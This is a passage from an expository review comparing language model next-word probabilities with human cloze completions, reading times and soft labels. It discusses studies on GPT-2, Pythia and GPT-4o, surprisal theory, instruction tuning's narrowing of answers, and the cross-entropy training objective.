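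The part of speech of the last word in the context made a smaller difference. GPT-2's predictions were further from human completions after numerals (0.049) and adjectives (0.016), and closer after prepositions (−0.026) and punctuation (−0.010). Nouns commonly follow both numerals and adjectives, and Ilia and Aziz suggest that GPT-2 has trouble predicting nouns because there are so many to choose from. This fits the shortfall on content words that Jacobs and McCarthy found.

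The regression's main result needs some caution because sampling noise is also larger in open contexts, so even a perfect model would seem to do worse there. GPT-2's errors may really be larger in open contexts, but the regression coefficient combines them with the noise. A better test would subtract the score a perfect model would get in each context.

Exact word matching could also exaggerate the gap, since it gives no credit for a word of similar meaning. Ilia and Aziz repeated the comparison with two coarser measures. In one, they replaced every word with its part of speech, so any two verbs counted as the same answer. In the other, they grouped words with similar meanings using word2vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers. On both measures, the model was still further from people than people were from each other.

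In some contexts, then, people and GPT-2 expect different kinds of words, so the gap is not only a matter of synonyms. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are rough. A part-of-speech tagger makes mistakes, especially on a text that breaks off after one new word, and the researchers put all the words that word2vec did not know into a single group.

### Pythia and the Peelle norms

The Peelle norms allow a somewhat different test. Researchers wrote the sentences for the norms, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. News articles like those in Provo could be in its training data, and a model that had memorised one would assign a higher probability to the author's word.

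In 2024, Jacobs and colleagues tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia-160M on these sentences. All three mostly gave human answers too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M's first choice matched people's most common answer in only 28% of sentences. The less common answers in people's top ten ranked as high in the model as they did among people, or higher, only 9% of the time. The model's 40 most probable continuations for a sentence never included more than about ten of the human answers.

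Some of this shortfall would occur even with an excellent model. The human shares of all the answers to a sentence add up to 1, but a model also gives some probability to words that nobody in the sample wrote, so its probabilities for the human answers must add up to less than 1. On the Peelle sentences, the models were also at a disadvantage because their input did not indicate that the next word had to be the last. This disadvantage does not apply to Provo, where the text continues after the missing word, but the models still differ from people there.

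In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), Cassandra Jacobs and Morgan Grobol compared cloze probabilities with the predictions of Pythia models of seven sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same collection of text, so differences between them mostly reflect size. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the text without duplicates matched people best, with a correlation of 0.49 between its probabilities and the cloze probabilities.

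A correlation of 0.49 means that a straight line would explain about a quarter of the variation in the data. The model's probabilities matched the human answers reasonably well for words that everyone gave and for words that one person in a hundred gave, and least well for words in between. For example, the model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to a word that three in four people supplied. The researchers counted only the first token of each answer, so the model's probability for the whole word could be lower than the reported figure but not higher.

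Jacobs and Grobol also corrected for the arithmetic problem by rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the human answers to each sentence, as the human shares do. Most answers still had too little probability, and the most popular ones may have had slightly too much. The model therefore distributed probability wrongly even among the answers that people gave, and predicting better where the sentence ends would not have fixed this.

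### Larger models and word sequences

In the Pythia family, larger models ranked the human answers more like people did. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues found little improvement beyond 410 million parameters. Longer training improved the match at first, then stopped helping, and the match declined slightly at the end. Removing duplicated text from the training data usually improved the match.

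Jacobs and Grobol offer an explanation based on word sequences. They counted five-word sequences in Wikipedia and used the counts to predict each next word from the four words before it. If a sequence never occurred, they used a shorter one and multiplied its score by 0.4. The model has no access to the meaning of a sentence or to any word more than four words back.

The smaller Pythia models correlated more strongly with these counts, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Human answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the counts and 0.01 with overall word frequency. So larger models relied less on short sequences, which people's answers hardly reflect. By contrast, reading-time studies often find that smaller models fit human data better.

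The evidence on meaning is more limited. The researchers used Pythia-2.8B to compute an average representation of each word that people or a model gave as an answer, based on the sentences the word completed. They then listed each word's 20 nearest neighbours among the human answers and among the model's answers. For example, the nearest neighbours of "bee" were "moth", "mosquito", "spider", "bug" and "bird" in the human data, and "moth", "mosquito", "insect", "bug" and "spider" for Pythia-2.8B.

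On average, the words that appeared on both lists made up 48.7% of all the words on either list for Pythia-70M and 49.8% for Pythia-2.8B. An overlap of 49% means that the two 20-word lists share about 13 words. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and model size made no significant difference when the lists were shorter. This result weakly supports the study's claim that larger models match people better in meaning, although another analysis, based on which words occur as answers to the same sentence, also favoured the larger models.

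The 2024 study drew a more pessimistic conclusion about meaning. It sorted answers into those that only people gave, those that only the model gave and those that both gave, then grouped the words in each set by similarity. The groupings agreed poorly across the sets. But sets that exclude each other's words are bound to differ to some extent. Neither study used the same scale to measure how well two groups of people would agree with each other, so we can't tell how much of the gap between a 49% overlap and full overlap is due to the model.

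These results only cover models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for much larger ones. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that current models predict text better than people can, so their predictions increasingly differ from human ones. A model that remembers an obscure fact or the exact wording of an earlier paragraph will confidently predict a word that most people would have to guess.

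Even GPT-2 can have this memory advantage over people. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) compared how well people and a small GPT-2 predicted the words of passages presented several times. On the first presentation, the two were about equally accurate. The model then became almost perfect, while people improved slowly. The correlation between their accuracies dropped to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. Provo's short passages and Peelle's single sentences give a model little earlier text to use, so comparisons based on them may underestimate the differences that longer texts would show.

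### From layer to layer

A network like GPT-2 computes its prediction in layers, each revising the output of the one before. An intermediate layer might match people better than the last one, which training fits most directly to the words authors wrote. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa. It uses the logit lens, which takes the step that normally converts the last layer's output into word probabilities and applies it to every layer.

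The correlation with the Peelle cloze probabilities generally rose from layer to layer and was highest at the last layer in all three models. Pythia-160M had the highest correlation, at 0.452. The predictions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed sharply between the last two layers, while the probabilities in Pythia rose gradually. The logit lens may underestimate how well earlier layers match human completions, because the models are not trained to convert those layers directly into words. Still, the experiment gives no sign that earlier layers contain a more human distribution that later layers distort.

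In the same experiment, the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. At the last layer, the correlation between the probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M was 0.92, while the correlation between Pythia-160M and people, computed in the same way, was 0.425. The two models were trained on different collections of text, so the difference from people is unlikely to come from one particular training set. It could come from something the models share, such as the training objective or the lack of any information about the cloze task. Agreement with people was also better for common answers than for rare ones, where even 100 human answers give only a rough estimate of a word's share.

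### What instruction tuning does to the spread of answers

Instruction-tuned models have the highest TVDs on Provo. ChatGPT scored 0.76 and 0.82, and Groot and colleagues measured 0.812 for Mistral-7B-Instruct before training it on human answers. On the same test passages, the TVD was 0.607 for GPT-2 and 0.443 between two groups of people. Adding an example context with several human answers to the prompt lowered Mistral's TVD only to 0.784.

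These figures do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because neither study tested the same model before tuning. ChatGPT and Mistral-7B-Instruct also differ from GPT-2 in size and training data and, unlike GPT-2, had to answer a request. Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning provide better evidence, though on other tasks.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports the average entropy of next-word predictions on human-written texts. Tuning lowered it from 1.86 to 1.17 (37%) for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but only from 1.85 to 1.73 (7%) for Llama 3.1, the next version at the same size. Tuning therefore made both models' predictions more concentrated, and the size of the effect probably depends on how the developers carried out the tuning.

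*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tests how language models choose a number, for example one of 30. Tuning reduced the entropy of the choices in every pair of untuned and tuned models measured, and some tuned models nearly always chose the same number. The favourite differed from model to model, and the untuned version's choices did not predict it. This matters for comparisons with people because a higher temperature could largely undo tuning that only sharpened a model's existing distribution, but it cannot restore the original order of the answers when tuning has produced a new favourite.

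Developers often follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracks the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of a response during this stage. The entropy of these probabilities fell steadily, and the responses became more alike. Such training does not favor preserving the range of answers that people would give, unless the score rewards that range.

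If a model's predictions are too spread out to begin with, some sharpening should bring them closer to people's, as it did slightly for GPT-2 on Provo, so lower entropy does not always mean a larger distance from people. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, compared the entropy of model predictions with that of human answers to the English Peelle sentences and the German sentences of the MuSe database. They first checked how many human answers a stable entropy estimate needs. By their criterion, the estimate had levelled off after 81 answers for 90% of the English sentences and after 111 for 90% of the German ones.

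Their models included a larger GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, a German GPT-2, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote two requests for GPT-4o. In Request A, they explained that people complete sentences differently and asked for one possible word, common or uncommon. In Request B, they asked for exactly one plausible next word. They either read the probabilities from a single reply or collected 100 replies and counted the words. The table shows the average difference between model and human entropy in bits, where a positive number means the model's predictions were more spread out than people's completions.

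| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +1.64 | +1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.40 | +0.75 |
| GPT-4o, probabilities, request A | −0.40 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4o, probabilities, request B | −1.54 | −1.80 |
| GPT-4o, 100 replies, request A | +1.06 | +1.41 |
| GPT-4o, 100 replies, request B | −0.61 | −0.80 |

Each extra bit corresponds to twice as many equally likely words, so GPT-2's predictions were about three times as spread out as people's answers to the English sentences. Part of this extra spread must come from continuations that would not end the sentence. Llama 2 7B Chat, given the same bare openings, was much closer to people. Instruction tuning may have contributed, but Llama 2 7B Chat is also larger and newer than GPT-2, and the study did not include its untuned version.

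The spread of GPT-4o's answers depends heavily on the request, so a single study can't measure it as a fixed property. With 100 replies per sentence, the model was too varied under request A and not varied enough under request B. The researchers also encouraged variety by setting the temperature to 1.5 and telling the model in their general instructions to imitate 100 people from different backgrounds. The entropies computed from probabilities are somewhat too low because OpenAI's interface supplied only the 20 most probable tokens.

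Averages also hide large errors in both directions. For "The mother was against swearing, calling it a", 86% of people wrote "sin", while GPT-4o's answers under request B varied widely, with the most common making up only 23%. For "The elite country club was luxurious and", people's most common answer was "expensive", at 26%, while GPT-4o answered "exclusive" 96% of the time. That share would have been even higher at the usual temperature of 1. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o comes closest to people among the models they tested but can't replace human answers. Their evidence concerns only how spread out the answers are, and a model could have exactly the right entropy for the country club sentence while still giving the wrong words.

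One study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), compares answers from untuned and tuned versions of the same models with people's, but on a different task. People and models list properties of abstract words, such as "hug" and "friends" for "sympathy". Given the same request, the untuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B gave answers closer to people's than the tuned versions did. The researchers warn that this is not a clean test of cause and effect, because the untuned models needed extra examples to do the task, and those examples influenced which kinds of properties they listed.

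### Newer models and other tasks

GPT-4o, released in 2024, appears to be the newest model that researchers have compared with cloze norms, but studies of related tasks include later models. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) uses a word-fluency test, in which participants name words that begin with a given letter. In 1,790 responses, people produced 476 different words. GPT-5.2 produced 158 in the same number of responses when set to reason at length, and 139 when set to reason briefly. GPT-4o produced 128, GPT-4.1 produced 73, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 148. On this test, newer models were not consistently more varied than older ones, and all were far less varied than people.

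*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models on sentence completions of the kind that market researchers collect, a task closer to the cloze task. Human answers had higher normalised entropy than those of any model tested, including Gemini 2.5, ChatGPT 4.1 and Grok 4.1. In a separate word-association task, however, Gemini 2.5's answers had higher entropy than people's when it was run at a high temperature and asked for several answers with probabilities. Changing how a model is prompted and sampled can therefore make its answers at least as varied as people's, at least by this measure, though the words may still differ from those people give.

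Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people on the same question. The ChatGPT essays used a more varied vocabulary on all six of the study's measures, and two newer versions, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from people. These results do not contradict the low variety across repeated answers, because the measures describe variety within one essay, such as how soon a word comes up again. A model could write thirty essays that each avoid repetition and still make nearly the same choices in all of them.

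### The age and size of the models

| Study | Human answers | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ilia and Aziz | Provo | BLOOM-176B and GPT-3.5 (2022) |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Peelle | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters (2023) |
| Jacobs and Grobol | Peelle | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters (2023) |
| Buxó-Lugo and colleagues | Peelle | Pythia, 160 million parameters (2023) |
| Groot and colleagues | Provo | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (2024) |
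| Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues | Peelle and MuSe | GPT-4o (2024) |

The detailed findings come almost entirely from small models. The effects of context and part of speech come from the smallest GPT-2, from 2019. Three other findings come from Pythia: the probability of 0.25 for words that three in four people gave, the benefit of size, and the role of five-word sequences. BLOOM is the only large untuned model in the table, and only its TVD and ECE are available. Research on small models continues. For example, *Correlating Language Model Surprisal With Cloze and Plausibility* (2026) tests them on 660 new pairs of sentences.

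There are practical reasons for this. Small open models run on ordinary research computers and give the exact probability of every token, while the companies behind the strongest models usually offer only the tuned version and limited access to its probabilities. Researchers can still collect 100 replies per sentence from such a model, as Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Large open models often come in both untuned and tuned versions, so researchers could also test the effect of instruction tuning directly on the Provo or Peelle sentences, but none of the studies in the table does this.

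## Reading times, and whether human completions are the right standard

Participants in the cloze task can think about an answer for as long as they like, but a reader usually looks at a word for less than a quarter of a second before moving on. People's expectations while reading may therefore differ from the words they type when asked for a prediction. Reading times give a second, indirect measure of expectation, because people read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones.

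Surprisal theory makes this relationship exact. John Hale proposed the theory in 2001 and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. As Buxó-Lugo and colleagues state it, the difficulty of a word $w$ in a context $c$ is proportional to its surprisal:

$$\text{difficulty}(w \mid c) \propto -\log_2 P(w \mid c)$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10. Each halving of the probability should therefore add the same amount of reading time.

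Levy's justification is that readers hold beliefs about the structure of a sentence, and that the effort of reading a word is the effort of revising those beliefs. He proved that if each possible structure fully determines the words, the KL divergence between a reader's beliefs before and after a word equals the word's surprisal (summarized in Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021).

An example is the sentence "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", which Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*. Suppose that after "dog" a reader gives 90% probability to the hiker finding the animal and 10% to the hiker realising something about it. Suppose also that "was" always comes next in the second case and never in the first. Then "was" has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Reading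 it raises the second interpretation from 10% to 100%, and the KL divergence of that change is $\log_2(1/0.1)$, which is also 3.3 bits.

One measure of reading time is gaze duration, or first-pass duration, which is the time the eyes spend on a word before they first leave it. Another, go-past time, also includes any rereading of earlier words before the eyes move on to the right. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and the reading time is the time between presses. Long and rare words take longer to read in any context, so researchers usually check how much surprisal improves a regression that already includes word length and frequency.

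### Two measures that rank models differently

The Provo Corpus has human completions and eye movements for the same passages, so Eisape and colleagues could compare five models on both. Three were transformers, the type of network behind most current language models: a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, XLNet and Transformer-XL. The fourth was a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. The fifth was a 5-gram model, based on counts of five-word sequences. In the table, a higher F statistic means surprisal improved the prediction of gaze duration more.

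| | KL divergence from completions | Correlation with gaze duration | F, no controls | F, frequency and length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 252.7 | 46.1 |
| XLNet | 2.39 | 0.41 | 260.5 | 46.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 3.27 | 0.39 | 238.3 | 30.5 |
| LSTM | 3.74 | 0.47 | 361.2 | 41.5 |
| 5-gram | 3.89 | 0.31 | 161.0 | 16.7 |
| Human completions | – | 0.36 | 198.1 | 30.9 |

GPT-2 is closest to people's completions, but the LSTM's surprisal correlates best with gaze duration. Most of the LSTM's advantage seems to come from word frequency. Its surprisal correlated at −0.63 with frequency, compared with −0.46 for GPT-2. If a model gives rare words a high surprisal in every context, its surprisal will correlate well with gaze duration even if the model makes little use of context.

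With word frequency and length controlled, the LSTM falls behind GPT-2 and XLNet, which are the best predictors of gaze duration and also the closest to the human completions. The two rankings still don't fully agree, because the LSTM predicts gaze duration better than Transformer-XL even though Transformer-XL is closer to the completions. Eisape and colleagues later trained the LSTM on people's completions to see whether it would predict reading times better.

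The last row shows that surprisal computed from people's completions predicts gaze duration less well than GPT-2's surprisal does, with or without the controls. This makes it harder to treat completions as the measure of what readers expect.

### Text, completions and expectations

Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, distinguish three probabilities of a word in a given context. The corpus probability is how often the word follows that context in a large collection of text. The subjective probability is how strongly a reader expects the word. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so psycholinguists estimate it with the cloze probability. The estimate would be accurate if participants answered by drawing at random from their own expectations, but they might instead pick the most likely word, reflect on what sounds right, or avoid typing a long word.

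Smith and Levy chose 300 four-word sentence openings that appeared often enough in a trillion words of web text for them to count what came next. They then collected continuations of the same openings from 134 students.

| Opening | Next word | Web text | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
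| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| | cake | never | 8.3% |

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between corpus and cloze probabilities was 0.52 for web text and 0.59 for books. People's answers were also more evenly spread than the corpus probabilities. In a statistical model of the answers, the corpus probability had an exponent of 0.79, where 1 would mean that people matched the text. If one word was 40 times as common as another in the text, people gave it about 18 times as often, other things being equal. A temperature of about 1.27 would flatten the corpus distribution to the same degree.

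People also favoured familiar words, concrete words and words associated with something in the opening. For example, "winter" brings "fall" to mind, even though "fall" seldom follows "winter and" in text because writers usually put "fall" first.

These biases might occur only in the cloze task, or they might also affect what people expect when they read. To find out, Smith and Levy had 38 students read sentences at their own pace, with two continuations for each of 179 openings. One sentence began "In the winter and fall the little town". Cloze probability predicted reading times after the researchers controlled for corpus probability, but corpus probability did not improve the predictions after they controlled for cloze probability. People who overuse "fall" in the cloze task therefore also seem to expect it too much when they read.

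Smith and Levy call this conclusion provisional. It held under further controls for familiarity and other word properties when they used the web counts, but the cloze effect was no longer significant with the book counts, which covered fewer of the items. If the conclusion is right, even a model that had learned the statistics of text perfectly would differ from readers' expectations, and not only from their answers in an artificial task.

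### Why GPT-2 predicts reading times better than completions do

Nair and Oh compared people's completions with the smallest GPT-2 on six measures of reading time. Four are eye-tracking measures: first-pass duration and go-past time, each for Provo and for short sentences from online novels. The other two are self-paced reading times, one for the sentences from novels and one for sentences by Brothers and Kuperberg, who varied how predictable a word was. For example, "glasses" is easy to guess after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", but not after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear".

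A word that nobody supplied has a cloze probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal. To avoid this, the researchers gave every such word the same small probability, 1/240 for a context with 40 answers. On all four eye-tracking measures, GPT-2's surprisal improved predictions that already used cloze surprisal, but adding cloze surprisal to predictions that already used GPT-2's did not improve them. On the two self-paced measures, the difference was not significant, and neither predicted the times very well.

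They then altered GPT-2's probabilities in three ways to see where its advantage came from:

| Distinction removed | Method |
|---|---|
| Fine differences in probability | Draw as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, then use the counts |
| Differences between similar words | Sort the tokens into 80 groups and give each word its group's total probability |
| Differences between rarer words | Give all tokens that occur less than once per 100,000 words the same tiny probability |

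Each change significantly reduced the fit to reading times, averaged over the six measures. The loss was clearest on Provo, where adding cloze surprisal now improved predictions based on the altered GPT-2. It was smaller for the sentences from novels, probably because they contain only common words, so the third change in particular could hardly affect them.

In the experiment that matters most for the cloze task, the researchers estimated GPT-2's distribution from as few answers as the human one, and GPT-2 lost its advantage. Much of that advantage therefore seems to come from having exact probabilities rather than from better expectations. A limited number of answers can hide differences in how expected a word is. In Smith and Levy's (2013) data, nobody supplied "who" after "After the show, a performer" or after "After the show, a performer bowed", so cloze data would treat it as equally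 unexpected in both cases, although the grammar makes it much less expected in the second.

This may also explain why completions did better in the 2011 study. Its reading experiment used only continuations that at least one of the 134 students had supplied, so it left out the words on which cloze data are weakest. The study also compared completions with corpus counts, which are a much cruder way to estimate probabilities than GPT-2.

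The result on similar words is harder to interpret because the 80 groups are broad, with an average of more than 600 of GPT-2's tokens in each. One group included "day", "month", "Thursday" and "February". Merging these words removes far more than the difference between "couch" and "sofa", although the loss of fit was similar with up to 1,000 groups. Nair and Oh also tried counting people's answers partly towards similar words, so that an answer of "couch" would lower the surprisal of "sofa". The resulting values predicted reading times poorly.

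### Larger models and reading times

Until about 2020, studies mostly found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for larger models. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and go-past times from ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, each larger model fitted the reading times worse than the next smaller one.

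The larger models erred mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability and therefore a very low surprisal, but people still take time to read the name. On such words, the surprisal of the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits. The regressions fitted more reading time per bit of surprisal for the larger models, which partly compensated for this but made the predicted times too long for function words such as conjunctions.

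Unlike the LSTM's lead on Provo, this pattern remains after controlling for word frequency. Oh and Schuler report that result from an earlier study of four GPT-2 models. The trend is the opposite for human completions, which larger Pythia models match better, according to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*.

The fit to reading times also depends on the amount of training text. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler found that most models of contemporary size fit best after about two billion tokens, and that the fit then gets worse. Developers train on far more than that. Oh and Linzen (2026) compare the 15 trillion words used for Llama 3 with the at most 100 million that an English-speaking child has experienced by age 12. They attribute the poor fit to the models'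 superior memory. In a Provo passage about an astronomer, for example, Llama 3's most likely next words were astronomers' names, including the correct one, "Carrington".

The effect could be an artefact of larger models having memorised the test passages from their training data. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules this out, since the effect persists in models whose training text doesn't overlap with the test passages.

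*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times mostly follow the statistics of very short word sequences. Preparing an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, so readers must often start to leave a word before they have fully worked out what the earlier text means. On the Provo corpus and an English novel, the models whose surprisal was most like that of two- or three-word sequences generally correlated best with reading times. Pythia models most resemble these short-sequence statistics after about two billion tokens of training, when they also fit reading times best.

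Michaelov and Levy used correlations with average reading times and did not control for frequency or length, which weakens the evidence. Those controls reversed the comparison between GPT-2 and the LSTM. Also, two quantities that rise and fall together during training may share a cause without one explaining the other.

The most recent results, from October 2026, show that the size effect is not universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three eye-movement datasets. The table shows the improvement in log-likelihood, averaged over the later part of training, from adding surprisal to a regression for total reading time that already included word length and frequency.

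| Parameters | Detective novel | News reports | Encyclopedia-style passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2,219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2,506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2,610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,642 | 396 | 28 |

The columns have different numbers of observations, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. Larger models fitted better on the novel, but beyond 160 million parameters they fitted worse on the other two collections. The explanation based on short sequences agreed with the results for news and encyclopedia-style text, but not with those for the novel. Genre alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the English data that support Michaelov and Levy's explanation also include a novel. A size effect found in one collection may therefore not hold in another. The Chinese models are also too small to show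 what happens at the scale of current commercial models.

### Whether model probabilities should replace the cloze task

Nair and Oh report that some researchers, including groups led by James Michaelov and Cory Shain, want to replace the cloze task with model probabilities. They can point out that model probabilities fit reading times better, and that a cloze study could need millions of participants to measure which of two rarely supplied words is more likely, while a model gives a probability for any word at once. People in a cloze study also produce words without time pressure, which may involve different mental processes from reading.

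Nair and Oh object that a model can fit reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) support this concern in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*. They compared surprisal with the brain's electrical responses to words and found that simple associations between words contaminate the models' surprisal, particularly in smaller models. The models that fit reading times best may therefore be poor guides to what people expect from the meaning of a sentence.

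The choice of measure can also change a scientific conclusion. Brothers and Kuperberg used cloze probabilities and found that reading time falls linearly as probability rises, contrary to surprisal theory. Researchers who used GPT-2 on the same reading times found the logarithmic relationship that surprisal theory predicts. In this case, more cloze data also favoured the logarithmic relationship. Across their six measures, Nair and Oh found that cloze surprisal improved the log-likelihood by about 150, compared with 92 for untransformed cloze probabilities. Still, a researcher who had chosen between cloze data and GPT-2 by fit alone could not have known which conclusion to trust.

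In *The predictive power of Cloze probability vs. LLM surprisal for N400 amplitude*, Schulz, Nakamura and colleagues suggest that whether cloze probability or surprisal better predicts the N400 depends on the task. The N400 is a brain response that is weaker for predictable words. When German participants read sentences and answered comprehension questions, surprisal from the largest model trained only on German predicted it best. When they had to complete a sentence after each trial, cloze probability predicted it better than surprisal from any of the four models tested. Participants apparently committed more strongly to the most likely word in the completion task, and the models' surprisal did not capture this.

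Reading time, too, reflects more than expectation. Timkey and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading deliberately difficult sentences, like the one about the hiker, and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values. Surprisal largely accounted for the extra time readers spent on the difficult word before moving forward, but no model's surprisal accounted for the extra rereading when they went back. The researchers attribute the extra rereading to repairing a mistaken interpretation. A model with perfectly human expectations would therefore still fail to predict some reading times.

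The case for replacing the cloze task with a language model is strongest for studying ordinary reading, which requires probabilities for many words that no participant would supply. The case is weak for studying which words people have in mind, because GPT-2's advantage disappeared when it had no more answers to draw on than the cloze data did.

### From completions to expectations in reading

A model whose predictions differ from people's completions may still predict their reading times well, because the two tests use different parts of its distribution. In the Provo passage about closed schools and buried cars, the total variation distance depends on the probabilities of "closed", "covered" and every other possible answer. Surprisal depends only on the probability of "blocked", the word readers saw, so even large errors in the probabilities of the other words don't affect the predicted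 reading time for "blocked".

Reading times are also a poor test of whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low overall. Timkey and colleagues suggest that success on forward reading makes it plausible that models' expectations are well calibrated to people's, but the regression used to predict reading times estimates from the data how many milliseconds to add per bit of surprisal. Suppose one model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.25 and 0.0025. The second model's surprisals are exactly twice as large, so a regression that adds half as much time per bit predicts the same reading times. A model could therefore fit reading times perfectly and still give people's answers too little probability, which is the main finding from completions.

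The two standards can require opposite corrections. Lowering the temperature brought the smallest GPT-2 slightly closer to the Provo completions, but *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites work in which making models' predictions more diffuse improved their fit to human data.

Completions still contain information about what readers expect. They predicted reading times better than corpus counts did, and about as well as GPT-2 when both relied on the same number of answers. Some of the mismatch between models and completions is therefore probably also a mismatch with readers' expectations, but the existing data do not show how much. Researchers could test this directly by putting people's most common answers into the sentences, as Smith and Levy did with "fall", and choosing answers that a model considers much less probable than people do. If people read those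 words faster than the model's surprisal predicts, the mismatch extends to reading.

A researcher who wants a model to reproduce the range of words people would write, or the labels they would give an NLI item, can compare the model with those answers directly. This comparison doesn't depend on how readers process a word in the quarter of a second they spend on it.

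## What changes in the training objective when an input has several labels

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss. Classifiers and language models mostly use the cross-entropy, which for an input with a single label $y$ is the log loss:

$$L_{\text{one}} = -\log q_y$$

A single label treated as certain is a hard label. A soft label is a distribution over the answers, such as the vote shares $p$. The loss then weights each answer by its share:

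$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

As with the log loss earlier, the votes fix the entropy $H(p)$, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the human one. For votes of 60/30/10, this minimum is 0.90. If the majority label is the only target, the loss can fall to almost zero.

The gradient shows how each target changes the model. In terms of the scores $s_c$ that softmax turns into probabilities, the soft-label loss is $\log \sum_u e^{s_u} - \sum_c p_c s_c$, so its derivative is the model's probability minus the target:

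$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial s_c} = q_c - p_c$$

Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising an answer's score when the model gives it less probability than the target does and lowering it when the model gives it more. The table shows this adjustment, $p_c - q_c$, for the earlier example of a model whose probabilities are 90/7/3.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
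|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares as target | −0.30 | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Majority label as target | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

If 60% of people choose the top label and the model gives it a higher probability, training on the vote shares lowers that probability until it reaches 60%. Training on only the majority label keeps raising it, though more weakly as it approaches 100%. The two targets differ only on inputs where people disagree.

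In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six judgements per image of a digit and trained small networks on either the majority label or the vote shares. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, training on vote shares instead of the majority label reduced the best network's KL divergence from 1.66 to 0.67. On unanimous digits, it was 0.18 either way. The simpler networks also improved on some unanimous images.

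### Majority labels and individual answers

A majority label is a different target from one randomly chosen person's answer. In the example, labels from 60% of people would push entailment up by 0.10, and labels from the other 40% would push it down by 0.90. The average push is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.90 = −0.30, the same as when training on the vote shares. With unlimited data, training on one random label per input therefore leads the model to the human distribution, but training on majority labels does not.

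*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses tasks with two possible labels. In its theory, a model trained on every individual label recovers the true probabilities, while a model trained on majority labels learns roughly the chance that a majority picks the more popular label. If 60% of people prefer a label, it wins the majority in 68% of groups of five people, 85% of groups of 25 and 98% of groups of 101. Collecting more votes per item and keeping only the majority label therefore makes the model more overconfident, with its scores growing roughly with the square root of the number of voters.

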